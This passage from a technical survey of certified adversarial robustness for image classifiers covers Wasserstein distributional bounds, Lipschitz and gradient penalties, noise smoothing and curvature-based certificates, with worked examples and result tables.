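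where φ(0) ≈ 0.399 is the height of the normal density at 0. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12, this is 7.0 instead of 8.3. The gain shrinks when σ is large or the smoothed classifier is very confident.

On CIFAR-10, Delattre and colleagues applied this correction to a smoothed LiResNet, which brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under a PGD attack. However, they used estimated local constants, so the larger radii are approximations and not certificates. They also think an attack aimed directly at the smoothed classifier would have found more adversarial examples, which would narrow the gap further by lowering the accuracy under attack.

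With a proven value of L, the correction would give a real certificate, apart from the sampling risk. The LiResNet trained with noise of 0.50 has a product bound of 6. Using this bound at σ = 0.12 and a probability of 1/2 lowers the constant from 8.3 to 7.7. ResNet-110 has a product bound of about 10¹⁰, so its corrected constant is practically equal to 1/σ.

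## Certificates on average loss from a smooth loss and a perturbation penalty

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) bounds the average loss that an attacker can cause over a set of images. The bound requires a limit on the curvature of the loss, whereas the certificates discussed so far limit the slope of the network's scores.

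### The worst loss in a Wasserstein ball

A set of n images defines a distribution with mass 1/n on each image. An attacker may move this mass but may not change labels. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is defined here as the smallest average squared Euclidean distance that mass must move to turn one into the other. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution the attacker can reach by moving mass an average squared distance of at most ρ. R(ρ) is the highest average loss on any distribution in this ball.

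Searching the ball directly is intractable for a deep network, so Sinha and colleagues replace the budget with a price. For a penalty parameter γ, each image x₀ has the surrogate loss

φ_γ(x₀) = sup over x of { loss(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖² }.

Here the attacker may move the image any distance but pays γ per unit of cost. For every γ ≥ 0,

R(ρ) ≤ γρ + E[φ_γ(x₀)],

where E is the average over the original images. To see why, suppose the attacker moves x₀ to x. By the definition of φ_γ, loss(x) is at most φ_γ(x₀) + γ‖x − x₀‖². Averaging over all the moved mass gives the inequality, because the average cost is at most ρ. Sinha and colleagues also rely on a stronger duality result. If the loss and the cost are continuous, the smallest value of the right-hand side over all γ equals R(ρ). The bound is therefore exact for anyone who can choose γ freely and compute φ_γ exactly.

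### Why the loss must be smooth

Computing φ_γ means finding the perturbation that maximizes the loss minus the penalty, which Sinha and colleagues prove is NP-hard for ReLU networks. It becomes easy if γ is large enough and the loss has a finite smoothness constant S, meaning that its gradient with respect to the image is S-Lipschitz. The loss then curves upwards by at most S in any direction, while the penalty γ‖x − x₀‖² curves upwards by exactly 2γ in every direction. If 2γ is larger than S, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere and is strongly concave, so it has only one maximum and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

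Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ S, which covers every cost with a curvature of at least 1. For squared distance, whose curvature is 2, any γ above S/2 is enough.

A two-class linear classifier trained with logistic loss has loss ln(1 + exp(−⟨w, x⟩)) on an image x of the first class. The curvature of this loss is at most ‖w‖²/4. If ‖w‖ = 4, the bound S is 4, and any γ above 2 makes the inner problem strongly concave.

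The slope of a ReLU jumps at 0, so a ReLU network generally has no finite S. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces a negative input t with eᵗ − 1.

A large γ also keeps the perturbations small. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss equals 2γ(x − x₀), so the attacker moves the image by the length of that gradient divided by 2γ. In the linear example, the gradient is never longer than 4, so for γ above 2 no image moves farther than 1. In general, if the loss has Lipschitz constant G, the limit is G/S. A loss with strong curvature relative to its slope therefore allows only small perturbations.

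### The training loop

Training minimises the average surrogate loss. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw an image x₀ and its label.
2. Starting from x₀, use gradient ascent to increase loss(x) − γ‖x − x₀‖². Sinha and colleagues take 15 steps.
3. Update the network's weights with one gradient step on the loss at the perturbed image.

Step 3 follows the gradient of φ_γ. A small change in the weights also shifts the best perturbation, but at a maximum this shift has no first-order effect on the surrogate. Unlike PGD training, the loop has no fixed radius or projection. The attacker moves each image until a further step would increase the penalty more than the loss.

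If γ is large enough for strong concavity, the loop approaches a stationary point of the average surrogate at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent does for the ordinary loss. Stopping step 2 early adds an error that further training does not remove. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training in Sinha and colleagues' implementation.

### Tight at one budget

At a fixed γ, let ρ̂ be the average cost of the perturbations that attain the surrogates. The perturbed images form a distribution inside the ball of budget ρ̂, and their average loss is E[φ_γ] + γρ̂. This equals the upper bound at ρ̂, so the bound is exact there. At other budgets the bound can be loose, because it is a straight line in ρ with slope γ that touches the concave curve R(ρ) at ρ̂.

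For example, suppose the input is a single number z, the loss is z and the only data point is 0. With γ = 2, the surrogate is the maximum of z − 2z², which is 1/8 and occurs at z = 1/4. The bound is therefore 2ρ + 1/8. The true worst-case average loss is √ρ, because a distribution whose average z² is at most ρ cannot have an average z above √ρ.

| Budget ρ | Bound with γ = 2 | True worst loss | Best γ for this budget |
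|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 | none (the bound approaches 0 as γ grows) |
| 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.125 | 1 | 0.5 |

Choosing γ = 1/(2√ρ) makes the bound exact at any positive budget. This choice is always available here because a linear loss has no curvature, so the inner problem is concave for every positive γ. With a neural network, a tight bound at a large budget can require γ below S/2, where gradient ascent may fail to find the supremum.

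### Unseen images

Sinha and colleagues extend the bound from the training images to the distribution they come from by adding an error term. The extended bound holds with a chosen probability for all budgets, penalties and network weights at once. For a network with d parameters and n training images, the error term scales with √(d/n), which exceeds 1 when there are more parameters than images. For comparison, a ten-class classifier that guesses at random has an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Sinha and colleagues concede that the extended bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

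They also point out that one can apply the duality bound directly to a set of test images. The bound then needs no error term, but it covers only perturbations of those images.

### Two experiments

The first experiment classifies points in the plane, drawn from a standard normal distribution, by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius √2. Sinha and colleagues removed all points at distances between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the centre to leave a wide gap between the classes. Of the remaining points, 70% lie inside the circle. They trained small networks with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units, once with ReLUs and once with ELUs, using γ = 2. For comparison, they trained the same networks normally and with single-step adversarial perturbations.

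Because most points lie inside the circle, a robust classifier should push its boundary outwards into the gap. With both ELUs and ReLUs, the penalty method pushed the boundary farther out than the other two methods did. With ELUs, for which γ = 2 made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data, the boundary was also symmetric around the centre. With ReLUs it was lopsided, so some directions had less protection than others.

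Sinha and colleagues plotted the certificate for the ELU network against the worst-case loss on test data. The two curves almost met near the training budget ρ̂, as the theory predicts, and the certificate stayed above the test loss at other budgets.

The second experiment used a network with three convolutional layers and ELUs, trained on MNIST. γ was 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21), or about 0.37. All the training methods compared reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Under PGD attacks, the penalty method made fewer errors than ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. The certificate again lay above the measured worst-case test loss.

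Both plots omit the statistical error term, so they compare the test loss with a bound for the training images. Extending the bound to unseen images would make it much higher. The test curve comes from gradient ascent, so at large budgets, where γ is small, the true worst-case loss could be higher than plotted.

### When the inner problem is not concave

For the MNIST network, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the rest, about 1,200 images if all 60,000 were used, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum and return a surrogate value that is too low. The inequality R(ρ) ≤ γρ + E[φ_γ] still holds for the true surrogate, but the computed value may not be an upper bound.

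Suppose the loss is 0.1 everywhere near an image but rises to 3 at a distance of 1. With γ = 1, gradient ascent starts at the image and stays there because the loss is flat. It returns a surrogate of 0.1, so the computed bound at ρ = 1 is 1.1. But an attacker with this budget can move the image to the point where the loss is 3. The true surrogate is at least 3 − 1 = 2, so a valid bound is at least 3. If 2% of the images had surrogates that were too low by 1.9, the average surrogate would be too low by 0.038, which matters for a network whose average loss is only a few hundredths.

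Sinha and colleagues suggest computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training image as an approximate check of concavity. The image in this example would pass because the loss is flat near it and the penalty curves upwards, so the loss minus the penalty curves downwards. The second derivatives there don't capture the rise in the loss farther away. A sound program would need a bound on the curvature over the whole region the attacker can reach, or a proven upper bound on the surrogate for every image that fails the test.

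Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic like the others when γ is small and the budget is therefore large. It matched or outperformed other heuristics against imperceptible attacks but did worse against attackers with large budgets.

### Average loss and individual images

The constraint limits the average squared distance that images move to ρ, so the attacker can move some images further than others. With 100 images and ρ = 0.01, the attacker can move every image by 0.1, or move one image by 1 and leave the other 99 unchanged. A bound on the average loss covers both attacks, but it doesn't show which images are safe.

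It does limit how many predictions can be wrong. When a classifier gets an image wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Hence

share of errors ≤ average loss / ln 2.

For example, suppose a network has an exact average surrogate of 0.05 at γ = 0.37. A budget of ρ = (36/255)², about 0.02, adds 0.0074, so the average loss is at most 0.0574 and the attacker can cause errors on at most 8.3% of the images. An attacker who moves every image by at most 36/255 stays within this budget, so the true robust accuracy at that radius is at least 91.7%, although the bound doesn't identify which images make up this share.

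This conversion is often loose. An image whose correct class has probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, so it counts as ten errors. Correctly classified images also contribute some loss.

Average loss can even rank a less accurate classifier above a more accurate one. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and each of the others about 0.09. It predicts correctly, but its cross-entropy loss is 1.61. A second classifier gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so it predicts incorrectly, but its loss is only 0.71. In *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen even with exact worst-case losses. Under cross-entropy, a classifier whose robust error is arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no robust errors.

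The individual surrogates contain more information than their average. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss at any x is at most φ_γ(x₀) + γ‖x − x₀‖², and the prediction is correct wherever this is below ln 2. An image with φ_γ(x₀) < ln 2 therefore has the certified radius

√( (ln 2 − φ_γ(x₀)) / γ ).

For a surrogate of 0.3 and γ = 2, the radius is 0.44. It is valid only if 0.3 is the true supremum for that image. Curvature bounds on the scores give per-image radii more directly.

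### Lipschitz penalties

If the cost is the distance itself instead of its square, the same duality leads back to Lipschitz constants. Let G be the Lipschitz constant of the loss and set γ = G. Moving an image by a distance t raises the loss by at most Gt and costs exactly Gt, so the attacker gains nothing and the surrogate is just the ordinary loss. For an average distance of at most ε, the bound becomes

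worst average loss ≤ ordinary average loss + G·ε.

Training with a multiple of G added to the loss therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (2018) uses this relationship to explain why Lipschitz-constrained networks are more robust, and treats robustness to adversarial examples as a special case. For cross-entropy and Euclidean distance, G is at most √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores, the same factor as in the margin certificate.

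For the loss z, G is 1 and the bound is exact at every budget, since moving the data point by ε raises the loss by ε. The bound is not exact for every loss, although the title of *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) states an equality. Le and colleagues give a counterexample in which the loss is |x| between −1 and 1 and |x|/2 + 1/2 elsewhere, and the only data point is x = 2. G is 1 because of the steep middle section, but the loss falls from 2 towards 0, so the attacker gains most by moving outwards, where the slope is 1/2. At ε = 1 the Lipschitz bound is 2.5 and the true worst loss is 2. The true worst loss depends on the steepest average slope from a data point to any other point, which can be much smaller than G.

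### Smoothing the loss with noise

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues requires smooth activations. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, 2020) instead smooth the loss by averaging it over Gaussian noise added to the image. If the loss lies between 0 and M and the noise has standard deviation σ, they prove that the averaged loss has a smoothness constant of at most 2M/σ² for any network, so the method also works for ReLU networks. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit and must be capped first.

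The constant 2M/σ² is about four times larger than necessary. In any direction, the second derivative of the averaged loss is the expected value of loss · (g² − 1)/σ², where g is the noise in that direction divided by σ. This expected value is largest when the loss is M wherever |g| > 1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.484·M/σ².

Both constants limit the useful budget. With squared distance and Yang and colleagues' constant, guaranteed concavity requires γ of about M/σ². The term γρ alone then reaches M, the highest possible loss, once √ρ equals σ. The smaller constant would extend this limit to about 2σ.

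Yang and colleagues also prove that, at the same budget, the worst-case loss of the smoothed classifier is never higher than that of the original one. However, they count the noise against the attacker's budget. Adding noise to an image with d values uses dσ² of the budget on average, and their surrogate subtracts γ times this amount. Their bound at budget ρ is therefore the bound of Sinha and colleagues for the averaged loss at budget ρ − dσ². For an MNIST image and σ = 0.1, the noise uses 7.84, while an attack at radius 36/255 uses 0.02. For a single image, a budget below 7.84 is too small for the noise alone, so the comparison is uninformative there. A useful guarantee has to count only the perturbation against the budget, as the original method does.

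Training estimates the average from a few noise samples. An average over finitely many noisy copies of a ReLU network still has kinks, so the concavity guarantee applies only to the exact average. Yang and colleagues report that their method improved empirical robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

### Upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks

Le and colleagues consider existing bounds from global Lipschitz constants and from duality either too loose or too expensive to compute. They return to plain distance as the cost and bound the worst-case loss of a ReLU network from both sides:

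ordinary loss + l·ε ≤ worst average loss ≤ ordinary loss + L·ε.

In Euclidean distance, L is √2 times the largest spectral norm of the network's local matrix J(x) over all inputs x. This definition uses the exact constant that Jordan and Dimakis studied instead of the product of the layers' norms.

The lower bound comes from an explicit attack:

1. Find a linear region of the network that extends forever in some direction, along which a wrong class gains on the correct one at rate l.
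2. Move a share ε/t of an image's mass a distance t in that direction, which costs ε on average.
3. Let t grow. The loss at the far point approaches l·t plus a constant, so the share ε/t contributes l·ε in the limit.

The two bounds meet if the steepest region of the network extends forever in its steepest direction and the only change in that direction is one class's output rising exactly as fast as another's falls. Le and colleagues show the bounds meeting for a classifier with two inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of 8 units. The lower bound rises to the upper one as their program examines more on/off patterns of the ReLUs.

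This result is less useful for images than the small example suggests. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every region is bounded and the attack in step 3 leaves the set of valid images. The upper bound remains valid, but computing L exactly is NP-hard. Le and colleagues also give a lower bound that is faster to compute and examines only the patterns at the data points, but it cannot certify anything.

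The version for smooth networks has an error in its lower bound, which uses the steepest slope at any input but no longer requires that slope to continue. Suppose a network has the scores tanh(x) and 0. The steepest slope of their difference is 1, so at ε = 10 the theorem gives a worst-case loss above 10. But the scores never differ by more than 1, so the cross-entropy loss never exceeds ln(1 + e), or about 1.31. The upper bound does not depend on this step.

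For transformers, Le and colleagues fall back on multiplying one constant per block. The product grows like n^(H/2), where n is the input dimension and H is the number of blocks. For an ImageNet image and 12 blocks, this factor alone is about 10³¹.

### Attacks with an average budget

Le and colleagues test attacks on image networks in their experiments. An ordinary attack may move every image by up to ε, whereas an attacker limited only by the average perturbation can move images close to the decision boundary less and others more.

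Suppose four images have true robust radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4, and ε = 0.5. An ordinary attack, which can move each image by at most ε, changes the first two predictions, so accuracy is 50%. If only the average distance has to stay below 0.5, the distances can total 2. Changing the first three predictions uses 1.4, and the remaining 0.6 is enough to move 43% of the fourth image's mass, which leaves an accuracy of 14%. If the average squared distance has to stay below 0.25, the squared distances can total 1. Changing the first three predictions uses 0.84, and the remaining 0.16 is enough to move 8% of the fourth image's mass, which leaves an accuracy of 23%.

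Le and colleagues' attack, WDA++, follows this strategy by estimating the distance at which each prediction changes and distributing the budget accordingly. They tested it on adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection. The table gives percent accuracy for five of these networks, with AutoAttack as the ordinary attack.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | WDA++, squared distance | WDA++, distance |
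|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 46.46 | 32.90 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 27.38 | 15.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 66.73 | 55.57 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 73.85 | 39.18 | 10.85 | 6.71 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 | 30.96 | 17.96 |

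Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness, but this is true only for an attacker whose budget is averaged over images. When they restricted their attack to at most ε per image, the first network had 74.05% accuracy, slightly above its 73.71% under AutoAttack. The large drops in the table therefore come from letting the attacker move some images farther than ε, and they don't contradict a certificate for individual images at that radius. They are the right comparison for a bound on average loss, which also has to cover attacks that move some images farther than others.

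The attack's effect depends heavily on how the attacker divides the budget. A simpler version of the attack moves half of each image's mass and leaves the rest in place. With squared distance, it reduced the first network's accuracy only to 77.09%. W-PGD, an earlier attack from *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, reduced it to 58.71%, and WDA++ reduced it to 46.46%.

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune existing RobustBench models against attackers with an average budget, which made the models more robust to such attacks.

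## Gradient penalties and curvature bounds

One backward pass computes the exact gradient of a network's loss at an image. A Lipschitz constant has to hold for every input, which makes it much harder to bound. Training can make the gradients at the training images small without computing a Lipschitz bound, but turning a small gradient into a certificate also requires a bound on how fast the gradient changes away from the image.

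### Penalising the input gradient

Drucker and LeCun introduced gradient penalties in the early 1990s under the name double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used them against adversarial examples. Their training minimises

loss(x) + λ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖²,

where the loss is cross-entropy and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

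A small gradient at an image does not by itself guarantee that the prediction is robust around it. Suppose the score difference between the correct class and its rival is 1 at the image, stays constant up to a distance of 0.01, and then falls with slope 100. The gradient at the image is 0, so a penalty on its norm is also 0, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.02.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can also be small where the classifier's scores change steeply. With two classes, it has length (1 − p)‖∇g‖, where p is the probability of the correct class and g is that class's score minus the other's. If g = 2, then 1 − p is about 0.12. Multiplying all scores by 10 makes ∇g ten times longer but reduces 1 − p to about two billionths, so the loss gradient shrinks by a factor of nearly six million. This scaling doesn't move the decision boundary, but the flat loss can make PGD fail,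 as Croce and Hein showed.

### The missing term

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what a certificate needs besides a small gradient. Here g is the probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability. Their error term ω(ε) is the largest amount by which g can fall below its linear approximation, over all images and all perturbations of length up to ε. For any such perturbation v,

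g(x + v) ≥ g(x) − ε‖∇g(x)‖ − ω(ε),

so the prediction cannot change within ε if the right-hand side is positive. For other distances, the norm of the gradient changes as in Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate. If g behaves as in the flat example, the gradient term is zero but ω(0.02) is at least 1, which rules out a certificate at 0.02.

The error term exists even for ReLU networks, but Finlay and Oberman could not compute it exactly for realistic ones. They sampled the largest errors over batches of images and fitted an extreme-value distribution to them, so the resulting radii are estimates rather than certificates.

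They also connected the penalty to the price an attacker pays in the Wasserstein method. If the loss has smoothness constant S and the attacker pays γ per unit of squared distance, with 2γ > S, their result is equivalent to

surrogate loss ≤ loss(x) + ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖² / (2(2γ − S)).

A gradient penalty of strength λ therefore corresponds to penalizing the attacker's perturbations with weight γ = S/2 + 1/(4λ). If S = 1,000 and λ = 1, γ is about 500, so the bound covers only attackers who are heavily penalized for even small perturbations. Training does not compute S, so the γ that corresponds to a given λ is unknown.

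Double backpropagation is slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman instead moved each image by 0.01 in the direction of the loss gradient and penalised the squared change in the loss per unit of distance. This needs only two ordinary backward passes. The penalty also reflects some curvature, because the loss can rise faster than its linear approximation. Training on ImageNet took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty.

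The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percent accuracy, with perturbations measured in the maximum norm. The attack columns use the best of four attacks on each image, including one that needs no gradients.

| Training | Clean | Attack, 2/255 | Estimated bound, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Estimated bound, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 0 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 83.98 | 46.10 | 0 |
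| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 73.41 | 53.98 | 41.68 |
| Gradient penalty, 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 80.60 | 29.59 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty, 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 79.34 | 41.31 | 44.70 |

The stronger penalty came close to the robustness of adversarial training in less than half the training time. One of the attacks did not use gradients, so flat losses are unlikely to explain the result. The estimated bound is less reliable. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, but the estimated certified accuracy does in three places, by up to 5.5 points. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images.

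On ImageNet, the stronger penalty raised the mean Euclidean distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.55 to 1.75, but lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) from 93.1% to 89.7%. For the penalised network, the mean radius was 0.26 with an estimated global Lipschitz constant and 1.23 with the bound that uses the local gradient. If a proven limit could replace the estimate of ω, much of this gain in radius might carry over to real certificates.

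### The curvature certificate

A bound on the second derivative provides such a limit. Let g again be the difference between the scores of the predicted class and one rival, let a be the length of its gradient at x, and let K be an upper bound on its smoothness constant. If g has second derivatives, K bounds their size in every direction.

1. At distance t from x, the gradient differs from ∇g(x) by at most Kt. The slope in any direction is therefore at most a + Kt.
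2. Adding up the slope from 0 to r shows that g can fall by at most ar + ½Kr² within distance r.
3. The rival cannot catch up while ar + ½Kr² is less than g(x).

Solving for r gives the certified radius

r = (−a + √(a² + 2Kg)) / K.

For g = 1, a = 1 and K = 1, the certified radius is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. With the same g, a global Lipschitz constant of 5 certifies a radius of only 1/5 = 0.2. If there are several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) proves the formula for any p-norm.

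As K approaches 0, the radius approaches g/a, which is exact for a linear classifier. At a point where the gradient is zero, the radius is √(2g/K). A smooth function that falls from 1 to 0 within 0.02 of such a point must therefore have a K of at least 5,000. A proven bound below 5,000 would rule out the flat example.

Entesari and colleagues also state when the curvature radius is at least as large as the Lipschitz radius g/L. For one rival, their condition simplifies to

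K ≤ 2L(L − a) / g.

With L = 5, a = 1 and g = 1, the limit is 40. Smaller margins make the condition easier to meet because the slope has less distance to grow over. If a = L, as in a network whose layers and activations all preserve gradient length, a curvature bound cannot improve the certificate.

Using both constants can certify a larger radius than using either alone. The slope at distance t is at most the smaller of L and a + Kt. With K = 40 in the same example, a + Kt reaches L = 5 at a distance of 0.1, where g has fallen by at most 0.3. Beyond that the slope is at most 5, so g needs at least another 0.14 to fall the remaining 0.7. The certified radius is therefore 0.24, while each certificate alone gives 0.2.

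The curvature bound can also prove that an adversarial example exists. Moving a distance t against the gradient lowers g by at least at − ½Kt². If a² ≥ 2Kg, g therefore reaches zero within

(a − √(a² − 2Kg)) / K.

For g = 0.3, a = 1 and K = 1, the distance to the boundary with this rival lies between 0.26 and 0.37.

### Bounding K through the layers

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived bounds on K from the weights of a network with smooth activations. With one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives of g is

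Σᵢ cᵢ σ″(zᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights that feed hidden unit i, zᵢ is the unit's input, and cᵢ is the difference between its weights in the two class scores. Only σ″, the second derivative of the activation, depends on the image. It lies between −0.096 and 0.096 for the sigmoid and between 0 and 0.25 for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Choosing each σ″ to make its term as large as possible gives one fixed matrix, and choosing each to make its term as small as possible gives another. The extreme eigenvalues of these two matrices bound the curvature.

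In a deeper network, every hidden layer adds curvature. Let r_I be the product bound from the image to the inputs of layer I, b the largest size of σ″, and s_I a bound on how strongly any unit in layer I can influence g. Then

K = b · Σ_I r_I² s_I.

The square appears because a perturbation of length t changes the inputs of layer I by up to r_I t, and the activation's second-order response grows with the square of that change. If the product bound is 10 times too large, the layer's term is 100 times too large. Computing s_I from the absolute values of the weights loosens the bound further because it ignores cancellation.

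Entesari and colleagues use a rule for chains of functions instead. If a program applies u and then v, the combined function has

K ≤ K_u L_v + K_v L_u².

The first term accounts for changes in the slope of u, and the second for changes in the slope of v as the output of u changes. The rule covers convolutions, residual blocks, and the ELU activation, whose second derivative does not exist at 0. On a six-layer MNIST network, the resulting bound gave larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's.

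The Lipschitz constants of the layers determine how fast K grows. Suppose six layers each have a smoothness constant of 1. The rule gives K = 2,016 if each layer has Lipschitz constant 2, but only K = 6 if each has Lipschitz constant 1.

### A certificate that uses more than one gradient

The simple formula uses only the value and gradient of g at the image. Singla and Feizi also evaluate g nearby. For a number η between 0 and 1/K, they compute

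D(η) = min over z of { ½‖z − x‖² + η g(z) }.

Every boundary point has g = 0, so D(η) is at most half the squared distance to the boundary, and √(2D(η)) is a certified radius. Because ηK is at most 1, the minimised expression is convex in z, so gradient descent can find its minimum. The program searches for the best η with up to 30 bisection steps and 20 gradient steps per bisection step. If the minimising z lies on the boundary, its distance from the input equals the certified radius, so the certificate is exact.

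For example, suppose the input is a single number t, g(t) = 1 − t and the image is at t = 0, so the true radius is 1. With the bound K = 1, the simple formula gives 0.73, while the search sets η = 1, finds z = 1 on the boundary and certifies the full radius. With a looser bound of K = 2, η can be at most 1/2. The minimum is then at z = 1/2, where D = 0.375, so the search certifies a radius of √(2D) ≈ 0.87, while the simple formula gives 0.62.

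However, Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from x to z, which is only 0.5 here. This is safe but shorter than even the simple radius. Using √(2D) instead would avoid this, since for the same K it is never smaller than the simple radius.

### Curvature as a training penalty

Singla and Feizi add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss, equal to the curvature bound K times a coefficient. The table compares fully connected sigmoid networks trained on MNIST without the penalty and with a coefficient of 0.01. The radii are averages, measured in Euclidean distance, and CROWN is the verifier based on linear relaxation.

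| Layers | Training | Clean accuracy | CROWN radius | Curvature radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 98.37% | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 | Penalty | 98.08% | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 98.37% | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 | Penalty | 97.71% | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 98.39% | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 | Penalty | 97.41% | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, the radius certified by the curvature bound shrinks about a hundredfold between two and four layers, and CROWN certifies a larger radius from three layers on. With the penalty, the curvature bound certifies the larger radius at every depth. A stronger penalty makes the certificate exact for 44%, 23% and 20% of test images with two, three and four layers, compared with 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01% without a penalty.

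Singla and Feizi combined the penalty with adversarial training and compared the result with two training methods based on convex relaxations, COAP and CROWN-IBP. At a Euclidean radius of 1.58, their networks with two, three and four layers had certified accuracies of 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2%. The best convex-relaxation result at each depth was about 45%, with clean accuracy 5 to 10 points lower than theirs. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, their lead was only about 1 to 6 points.

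The certified accuracies in these comparisons may be too high, because Singla and Feizi by default computed the certificate only against the runner-up class, and another class can have a closer boundary. The relaxation-based methods are also weak baselines for Euclidean distance, where a naive Lipschitz bound can beat several verifiers of the CROWN family.

### CIFAR-10 and Lipschitz methods

Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their comparison with other defences because shallow fully connected networks do poorly on it. Entesari and colleagues compared convolutional networks with two Lipschitz methods: CRM, which enlarges certified margins through the loss, and SLL, the 1-Lipschitz residual layer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

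| Network | Method | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | CRM | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | Curvature | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| 6 fully connected layers | CRM | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.60 |
| 6 fully connected layers | Curvature | 62.10 | 52.09 | 40.80 | 29.17 |
| 3 convolutional, 1 fully connected layer | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
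| 3 convolutional, 1 fully connected layer | SLL and curvature | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

The curvature method certified more images than the Lipschitz method in every pair, though with SLL it lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. But CRM is not the strongest Lipschitz method for networks of this size. Huang and colleagues, who deleted inactive units, reached 54.3% certified accuracy at 36/255 with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. That is about 5 points above the curvature result with the same numbers of layers.

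The curvature certificate can still be close to tight. Another six-layer network of Entesari and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 56.19%, a certified accuracy of 47.16% at 36/255 and an accuracy of 48.46% under a PGD attack. So at most 1.3% of test images were robust but not certified. The provable attacks alone gave a weaker upper limit of 49.74% on robust accuracy.

### ReLU, depth and accuracy

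ReLU networks generally have no finite K, so the curvature certificate, like that of Sinha and colleagues, needs smooth activations. Sharpening the bend in softplus brings it closer to ReLU but raises the curvature. Keeping softplus within 0.01 of ReLU everywhere requires a second derivative of about 17 at the bend, compared with 0.25 for standard softplus. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi instead bound g from below by a quadratic function inside a ball around the image. Averaging over Gaussian noise, as Yang and colleagues do, also limits curvature. For a yes/no prediction and noise with standard deviation σ, Singla and Feizi prove that the curvature is at most 1/σ².

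A local bound could tighten K in deep networks, as it does for Lipschitz constants. Singla and Feizi bounded σ″ only within a ball around the image, which raised the mean radius of an ordinary two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58. A straightforward version brought no significant gain in deeper networks. Their procedure, as described, also does not justify the larger radius it reports, because it computes the local bound inside the ball that is already certified, and a local bound cannot certify anything outside its ball.

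Keeping K small also restricts which classifiers a network can represent. Suppose three points are spaced s apart on a line, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in another. If g is M at the outer points and −M at the middle one, its second difference is 4M, so K must be at least 4M/s². Halving the spacing quadruples the required K but only doubles the required Lipschitz constant. In Singla and Feizi's experiments, the stronger penalty that made 20% of certificates exact for the four-layer network lowered its clean accuracy from 98.2% to 95.2%. Entesari and colleagues' network with six convolutional layers had a clean accuracy of 80% with ordinary training and 61% with curvature training. Their fully connected network lost no accuracy, but it reached only 62% with ordinary training.

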